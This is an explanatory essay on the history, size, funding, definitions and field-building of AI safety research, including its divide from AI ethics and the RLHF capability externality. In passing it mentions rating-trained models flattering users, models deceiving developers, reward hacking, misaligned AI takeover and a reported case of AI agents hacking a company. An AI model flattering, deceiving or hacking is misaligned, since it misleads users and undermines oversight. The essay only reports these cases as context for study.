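# How computer scientists organise internationally around AI safety: funding, careers and influence

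## Where organised AI safety research came from

AI safety research is research meant to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define it. In 2000 the only organisation devoted to it was a small charity in the United States. By 2026 the field had its own funders, training programmes, research organisations and joint scientific reports, and people worked on it in companies, governments and universities.

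An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. As a result, nobody can tell from reading the program what it will do in a new situation, and much of AI safety research stems from this problem. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, trains on text and produces text. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models.

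Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. If developers train a model to win high ratings from users, for instance, it may flatter them instead of helping them.

An AI safety evaluation tests a model for capabilities or tendencies that could lead to harm. Several frontier AI companies test whether their models have biological knowledge that an attacker could misuse. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get, so a test score alone is not an estimate of risk. GovAI, a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should handle AI, describes one attempt to estimate this risk in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Luca Righetti assumed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points,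 and also helped them plan attacks. Under his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Outside reviewers arrived at similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty.

### How computer science pays for and judges its work

Most academic computer scientists work for a university, which typically pays professors' salaries and expects them to raise much of the other money their research needs. This usually comes from state grants. A researcher writes a proposal, a public agency asks other specialists to rank the proposals, and the winners get a few years of funding for students and equipment. In the United States, much of that money came from the armed forces. Finn and DuPont (2020) note in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that military funding dominated computer science during the Cold War. Company laboratories are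 the other main employer. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, a scientist could work on computing without applying for defence money.

Peer review is the ordinary test of a finding. The authors submit a paper, and unpaid specialists advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, even the fastest conferences take about three months, so researchers post preprints, papers that no reviewer has yet checked, on public servers. By the time a conference opens, most people have already seen the big papers on social media, as Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is a news outlet. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also pays for AI safety research.)

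Rising costs have shifted the centre of the discipline towards companies. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a few graphics processors. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 of them and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Physicists and programmers in the Cold War

Scientists organised around the dangers of their own work long before they did so over AI. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other signatories issued a manifesto calling on scientists of every political persuasion to discuss the threat from thermonuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, as guests of the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton. They included seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, and one from China.

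The Pugwash conferences existed for dialogue between the Cold War blocs. Participants came as private individuals, not delegates, so a Soviet physicist and an American one could try out ideas that neither government had approved. Many of them also advised those governments and took their conclusions home. According to the organisation's own history, on the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* page, the meetings played a background part in preparing several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the later conventions against biological and chemical weapons. That is the participants' own judgement, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the meetings. Smaller results are easier to trace. In 1987, for example, Pugwash helped arrange the first visit by Western chemical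 weapons specialists to a chemical production complex in the East bloc. The work cost little money, and in 2003, after more than 275 meetings, the organisation had three full-time staff. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, one of the manifesto's signatories, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

In 1981 researchers at the Xerox centre started a mailing list about computers and nuclear war, which colleagues from Stanford joined. The list led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which registered as a non-profit in early 1983. That March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan for automatic defence against Soviet missiles. CPSR had no one to negotiate with. Instead, its members spoke as people who built such systems, telling the public and the government what computers could not do reliably. At first they did this more through articles,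 talks and slide shows than by appearing before Congress, and CPSR's own guidelines barred it from lobbying for particular laws. Finn and DuPont report that even before Reagan's announcement, members had debated whether to object to the military use of computers on moral and political grounds or only on technical ones. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, pressed for the technical case.

David Parnas, an outsider, made that case best. He had consulted for the military for years and had no objection to defence work, but in June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising on the system's computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a machine whose behaviour varies smoothly, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can analyse it mathematically and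 trust the result. Software doesn't behave this way, and it has too many possible states for anyone to check them all. Programmers make it reliable by running it under real conditions and fixing what breaks. This was impossible for missile defence because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand, the enemy would choose the conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a bug.

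CPSR sponsored a debate on the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year. Chuck Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued that engineers could make the software reliable by building it as a hierarchy of separate modules. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, summarises the two sides as "We can't test it" and "We can build it", and thinks Parnas had the stronger argument. Bowyer also notes that this does not settle the political question, since a defence that might fail could still make an adversary hesitate.

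Computer professionals never agreed on whether software for missile defence could be made reliable enough. A *Statement on SDI* (1985) in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy disputed colleagues' claims that sufficiently reliable programs were impossible. According to Slayton's *Speaking as scientists*, physicists reached some consensus in this controversy by appealing to natural laws, while computer professionals, who had to discuss complex systems and how people build them, stayed divided. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, counted nearly 7,000 researchers who had pledged to refuse missile-defence funds, including almost 60% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. AI safety researchers are closer to the programmers' position than the physicists', because they have no law of nature that tells them how a trained model will behave.

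CPSR won some arguments. The FBI dropped a plan to track people's movements through its national crime database, and CPSR's president at the time said the group's 1988 report was publicly credited for the decision. But membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, just as the Cold War was ending and foundation grants were becoming scarce. A gift of $275,000 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new internet-rights group, probably saved CPSR from collapse. The donors earmarked the money for online civil liberties, which had interested few members, and some of the founders complained that lawyers were now doing most of the work. CPSR lasted until 2013, with fewer and fewer members.

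### From one charity to a field

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. They first aimed to build advanced AI themselves. The institute's tax filings stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Within a few years the institute had turned mainly to the dangers of advanced AI.

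Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was developing the worry in academic work. He published a paper on human extinction in 2002 and, in 2003, a now-famous thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal leaves them out, not because it is hostile to them. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the author and donor James Martin.

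*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, describes a director and three salaried researchers who took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. The first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main focus almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's whole future, and the chapter on AI grew so long that it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute had held its first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded company DeepMind.

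More working AI researchers supported AI safety research after a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and the grants that followed it. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. GovAI says it began at about the same time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the audience for AI safety grew over the following year. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, observed that far more people, including policymakers, were now discussing extinction risk from AI, and that the discussion had improved. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. Although MIRI is a research institute, its leaders thought alignment work very unlikely to succeed in time, so they put policy and public communication first, aiming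 for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, even though its subject was more popular than ever. The university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and, by the institute's own account, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025, took a record 74 fellows through its three-month programme, and planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

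### Why academics kept their distance, and why that changed

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

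The divide between early AI safety researchers and academic computer scientists was partly social. Yudkowsky came from outside the universities and drew recruits with online essays and a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that carried posts on transhumanism as well as alignment, and where established researchers found confident claims with little support. The forum's regulars also made little effort to reach those researchers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside academia had given him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

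Early AI safety researchers would have struggled to win academic support even with better manners. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and the Oxford institute started with none of these. There was also very little to experiment on. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, recalls that when it began, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that could beat the best human players at Go but had little practical use. Researchers could not test machines far more capable than any that existed, and computer science rewards results that reviewers can check.

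Capable language models removed much of that obstacle. A doctoral student could now give a real model a task, measure how often it misled its user, and write up the result within months. Powerful AI stopped sounding like science fiction, and students went looking for supervisors. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Krueger and Saphra are only two sources, but the dates fit what they describe. Bostrom's paperclip argument had been in print for almost twenty years when ChatGPT appeared, so argument alone had not persuaded most academics. But *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico meeting and the Berkeley centre all came years before ChatGPT, so some academics had been persuaded without it.

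### Where AI safety researchers work

Researchers now work on AI safety in universities, companies, non-profits and government institutes. Universities let researchers choose their questions but have the least money; the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Frontier companies have the models and computing hardware, though not every employee can use them. Since about 2022, these companies have been stricter about what staff may publish. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications.

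Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to work as quickly as companies and as freely as universities, and most rely on donations from donors who share their worries about AI. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models and fund or conduct research on their risks. People move between all of these. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began as a project. By 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

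## Who belongs to the field, and how large it is

Measuring the size of a research field requires deciding who belongs to it. This is harder for AI safety than for physics, where universities have dedicated departments and people rarely dispute who works in them. AI safety has few such institutions, and it has no leading journal or established peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. One estimate for 2025 put the field at about 1,100 people, while a database of research papers held more than 50,000 articles on the subject from the preceding six years. Most of the gap between these figures comes from differences in how the field was defined.

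### A definition by purpose

The simplest way to define the field is by purpose. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It covers any kind of harm, so it includes both a project to stop a hiring program from marking down women's applications and a project to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a bioweapon.

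Research on present harms such as bias, surveillance and lack of accountability is usually called AI ethics or responsible AI, and it has its own conferences and networks. Much of it is also AI safety research under the Safety Conception, but some is not, because it has aims other than reducing harm. For example, a philosopher may ask when a government can legitimately leave decisions to an algorithm. Work on accountability mostly seeks justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and some researchers want to build AI that improves political representation.

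Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the definition if shown it, but that people in the field often depart from it in practice. One common departure is to reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because misaligned powerful AIs may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in an engineered system, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. Taken strictly, this view would exclude Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought many people into the field but uses no engineering methods.

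Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between these usages by asking which concept of AI safety would be most useful. The concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm. They argue that a concept restricted to future catastrophes does poorly on the first test because it leaves out too much. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work on both large and small harms. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained such things.

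For the second test, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they should prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm because it rules nothing out in advance. They also think a narrow definition invites gatekeeping. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that added an argument about future systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also exploit a narrow definition by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. This is a form of safety-washing, which means presenting work or statements as safety efforts mainly to improve a company's reputation.

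The comparison of the three communities is close to true by definition, because a community that always picks the projects that reduce harm most can't do worse than one that picks from a shorter list. Some worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it wouldn't. But ranking the projects is hard, because the two sides share no scale for weighing unfair loan refusals, which investigators can count today, against a disputed chance of human extinction. If everyone adopted the Safety Conception, they would still have this argument, but within one field.

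The definition of AI safety has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same venues, and companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also think that funders should consider projects that don't mention catastrophe, and that politicians who want advice on AI safety should hear from experts on both kinds of harm.

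The news outlet Semafor reported in 2024, in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic*, that the term "AI safety" had spread from existential risk to matters such as bias, and that some in the field criticised the change while others praised it. *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) draws a narrower boundary, classifying much of what the AI safety community does as indirect work, including tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and policy. Nguyen and Barnett don't say this is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. But someone who cares only about aligning superhuman AI would get a much smaller head count than the ones below.

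### Counting people

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), Stephen McAleese counted people through the organisations that employ them. He made a spreadsheet of known AI safety organisations, with each one's founding year and its size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time staff count as one. He estimated each organisation's size by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and what it had published, then making what he calls an intuitive guess.

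The count for September 2025 was 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research, at 67 active organisations. The largest were the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), and Google DeepMind and the non-profit Apart Research (30 each). More than half the organisations on the list had five people or fewer. Another 500 FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organisations, some of which, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also appear on the technical list. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

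An exponential curve fitted the technical numbers best, with growth of 21% a year. At a constant yearly growth rate *g*, the time a quantity takes to double is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

For *g* = 0.21, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.191, or about 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and so doubled in about 3.2 years. McAleese also gives a growth rate of roughly 30% for non-technical work, but a straight line fitted that data well. With linear growth, the same number of people join every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises and there is no fixed doubling time.

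In 2022 McAleese built a model that predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. His count for 2025 was initially 620, but he corrected it to 604 after a reader noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The corrected total is still a quarter above the forecast, but the new spreadsheet includes organisations that the old one missed, so the difference doesn't show that the field grew faster than expected.

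McAleese's 21% growth rate relies on the crude assumption that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a start-up. His curve shows about 50 technical FTEs in 2015, but one reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overstating the early numbers makes growth look slower, so this error by itself would make 21% an underestimate.

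The total for 2025 is probably too low as well. Readers were surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40. He had counted teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and he accepts that many other employees may contribute part of their time. The list includes a few professors' groups, but it won't include a computer scientist who studies how models fail and has never called this work "AI safety". The only Chinese group on the technical list is a team of ten at Peking University. Another reader pointed out that McAleese had repeatedly revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50–100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese attributed part of the revisions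 to his change of model, so this estimate is a guess, though a plausible one.

The count also includes some people whom a narrower definition would leave out. The technical total includes 20 people at the training programme MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre and shared workplace in Berkeley, not all of whom do research. The non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are known mainly for work on present harms, but academics who study algorithmic bias are mostly missing. McAleese's definition is therefore broader for policy organisations than for universities, and the total is best read as the number of people at organisations that he and his contacts recognise as part of the field.

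Counts from 2026 are narrower. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the safety staff at the leading AI companies alone and concluded that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If McAleese's list had grown by 21% for another year, it would have reached about 730 technical FTEs by September 2026, but that is a projection and nobody has counted them.

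### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts articles instead. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of all AI research, even though the yearly output of safety articles had risen by 312%. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

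These numbers use a deliberately broad definition, which counts research on getting AI systems to do their job in real use while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes alignment, explainability, unwanted bias and robustness (a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs). Staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that predicted relevance from keywords and other clues, kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. It ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its collection. ETO warns that its figures are estimates and that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

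The table below shows ETO's later figures, covering 2019 to 2024, for the five countries with the most articles. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. The last column covers only the most-cited tenth of articles.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in yearly output | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 30% |
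| China | 6,772 | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 2% |

According to ETO, Chinese organisations produced a little over half as many articles as American ones, but their output was growing much faster. At the average pace of those five years, Chinese output doubles about every two and a quarter years and American output about every seven. The real Chinese total is higher, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The two editions of ETO's data can't be treated as one trend, because the share of safety articles with American authors is 30% in the earlier edition and 21% in the later one, a bigger drop than one additional year could plausibly cause.

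The later edition implies a worldwide total of roughly 56,000 articles, or more than 9,000 a year. McAleese's 604 technical researchers would each have had to write about fifteen a year to produce that many, so most of the authors are clearly people he didn't count. Tsinghua University had 588 articles and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, and neither appears on his technical list. Many of these authors presumably work on safety part-time, or wrote a single paper on robustness and went back to something else. McAleese's method would count such a person as a small fraction of an FTE at most, whereas ETO counts the paper in full.

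ETO's article count also misses much of what people at AI safety organisations produce. It normally leaves out research agendas and arguments about what fairness should mean, and its classifier is less likely to accept public policy research, so it excludes a large part of the work of McAleese's 500 non-technical people. Companies keep some results private. Transformer adds that some researchers who expect human-level AI soon don't want to spend time writing papers. ETO's ten most prolific companies include IBM, Amazon and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so article counts alone would overstate Bosch's importance to AI safety relative to Anthropic's.

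Even broad definitions of the field differ in what they include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard research on privacy as AI safety research, while ETO excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO counts only the direct effects of a system, so it also excludes studies of how widespread AI might gradually destabilise governments, a central question for many people who worry about catastrophic risk. A broad definition can therefore leave out topics that a narrow one includes.

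### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

If AI ethics is part of the field, one would expect its researchers to work with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) checked whether they do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers with whom.

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning and language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched a great deal of unrelated work. They then used a language model to screen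 the title and abstract of each match and remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Just 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same community, compared with about half if two groups of roughly equal size paired at random. When the researchers shuffled the community labels or rewired the links at random, they got nothing like this pattern, so the way the network is built doesn't explain the separation.

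However, the figure describes specialists better than the whole network. Of those 4,564 authors, 51% had published on both sides or used the keywords of both, and so counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages agree exactly if every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so the calculation must have left out links to mixed authors or assigned those authors to a side. Either way, the abstract's "over 80% of collaborations" doesn't reflect that the largest group of regular authors belongs to neither camp. Sorting people by keyword is also imprecise, because the safety list contains "testing" and "validation", which an ethics researcher could easily use in passing.

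The distances between people suggest a milder separation. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of author pairs who could reach each other in five steps or fewer, where each step links two co-authors. The share was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for a safety and an ethics researcher, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. In a network with shuffled labels, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would have been within five steps, so the gap is real, but part of the apparent divide arises because ethics researchers are also far from one another. At seven steps, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

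A few well-connected people link safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and the top 5% lay on 88%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile and depends on a few brokers. Their own comparison with shuffled labels weakens this conclusion somewhat, because the top 1% still lay on 53% of the paths and the top 5% on 86%. Any co-authorship network with a few professors who co-author very widely would show a similar pattern. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a community from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is better evidence that prominent researchers account for a disproportionate share of the links between communities.

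The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out preprints, journal articles and company reports, which make up most of what many people at safety non-profits publish. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead compared the content of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, gathered from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and various individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risk categories.

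Many topics appeared almost entirely in one group's papers. Ethics researchers studied the climate effects of AI, automated management of workers, and people's lack of ways to challenge decisions. Safety researchers studied attackers who tamper with the reward signal that an AI system learns from, and systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Both groups worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and secrecy about training data, but they often approached these problems differently. On interpretability, for example, ethics researchers asked whether a person refused a loan could get a usable explanation, while safety researchers wanted to monitor and control what a model was doing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of the two sets of papers had converged over the years, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers.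 They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### Whether to join the two communities

People on both sides give reasons for keeping AI safety and AI ethics apart. Critics on the ethics side argue that a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. For them, a shared label is a risk because the better-known worry could crowd out the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how this can happen without open conflict, when each group uses the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own work. Critics on the safety side complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a training process. Specialisation is also useful, because someone who studies whether models deceive their developers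 needs different training from someone who studies how welfare offices use software, and neither gains much from attending the other's conference.

The argument for joining the AI safety and AI ethics communities starts from the problems they share. A flawed benchmark misleads fairness and safety researchers in the same way, and if they don't read each other's work, both will waste time discovering the flaw. Roytburg and Miller add that each community gives policymakers incomplete information. They say international reports on AI safety have neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics offers few technical solutions and doesn't deal with long-term catastrophic risks.

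They propose benchmarks that test a model for both at once, such as whether it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They also want conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Auditors looking for discrimination could use the interpretability tools that safety researchers developed, and safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could use ethicists' methods for asking the affected people what those values are.

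Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about how far the camps can be joined. They recommend that researchers work together on particular problems and state openly where they still disagree. They reject open hostility, polite avoidance, and truces in which both camps attend the same event but talk past each other. They don't address whether the communities or their moral outlooks could merge, and they expect that joint problems will bring people closer but don't show it. Much of the quarrel is about which harms matter most, so this seems the more realistic plan, since a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher can fix a benchmark together without settling whether extinction is a serious prospect.

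The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI set out to bring the safety and ethics communities together, though Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

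## Field-building: the argument and the record

Much of the growth in AI safety research was planned. Since about 2015, funders and non-profits have paid for conferences, student groups, fellowships and grant competitions to attract more people to the subject, work they call field-building. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as efforts to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety as an intellectual community. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good for the money. The movement's donors took up AI risk early and still pay for much of the field.

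A foundation might give a professor $150,000 to study how image-recognition systems fail because it wants a correct and useful paper, or because it wants to build a field. A field-building grant can succeed even if the paper leads nowhere, provided the professor stays with the subject and a couple of students go on to work on it. Advocacy, by contrast, is meant to change what voters, companies or governments do. MIRI's campaign for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI is advocacy, whereas a summer school for doctoral students is field-building. A conference can do both if it recruits researchers and produces an open letter.

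### Four premises

The case for field-building depends on four premises:

1. Capable people are the scarce input to AI safety research.
2. Programmes bring in people who would not have come otherwise.
3. More people produce research that lowers the risk from AI.
4. That research does not speed up dangerous capabilities by more than it helps.

Coefficient Giving firmly holds that talent is scarce. Its *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to found new organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* adds that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

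But the field does not seem to be short of applicants. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024 that supports university AI safety groups, also runs a research training programme called SPAR. It received 6,000 applications for one SPAR round in 2026 and expected to accept well over 500 people. If programmes turn away most of those who want to join, the shortage may be of mentors, jobs, or people who can judge proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues for the last of these. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but they depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects.

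Field-builders can reply that applicants vary in quality. Kairos found that strong applications had increased, but more slowly than applications overall. A shortage of mentors and grantmakers is also a shortage of people, though research training may not supply them. In April 2026, Kairos concluded that the field now lacked generalists, who can run projects and organisations, more than it lacked researchers. Kairos and Coefficient Giving were both hiring for the roles they called scarce.

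A programme's counterfactual effect on the field is the number of people it brings in who would not have come otherwise. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each result by hand. If half of those 80 people would have entered the field anyway, the programmes added about 40.

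Kairos believes that a large share of the 80 moved mainly because of its work, since many had dealt with no other AI safety programme and surveys before and after its programmes support this. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who had dealt only with Kairos might have found another programme a month later. Many recent applicants also said that news events, such as OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face, had sparked their interest. A better test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly got into SPAR with those of applicants who narrowly missed. SPAR turns away around nine in ten applicants, so there would be many people to compare.

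Even people who would have entered the field anyway may enter it sooner. Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. Gaining a year of a good researcher's time matters a lot to someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years, but hardly at all to someone who expects that in 2060.

The belief that more people will produce useful research has a problem, which *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* compares to a pyramid scheme. A newcomer who recruits two others seems to have multiplied their impact, but if every recruit reasons this way, nobody does the research. Having some recruiters is still justified because some people are better at helping researchers than at being researchers, but this doesn't establish how many recruiters there should be.

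A harder problem is that nobody knows which research will matter. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists about how human-level AI might go wrong and what the community should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer, a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected. If specialists disagree this much about the danger, some of them are probably working on the wrong problem. Field-builders can respond that this is a reason to recruit more widely, since a field with many approaches is more likely to include one that works. That argument holds only if the newcomers work on different topics.

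### Human feedback and the problem of helping too much

A capability externality occurs when research meant to make AI systems safe unintentionally makes them more capable. The best-known possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed and AI companies then built into their products.

RLHF starts with people who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

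P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. This method is attractive for alignment because it doesn't require a written definition of a good answer, which nobody can provide.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also made up facts less often. OpenAI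 used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT.

RLHF made models both better behaved and more useful by the same mechanism. GPT-3 already contained a lot of knowledge, but it often continued a question with more questions instead of answering it. Once it followed instructions, ordinary people could use it, and the resulting product brought the companies money and competitors. Someone who thinks the world needed more time to prepare for powerful AI can reasonably see that as a serious drawback.

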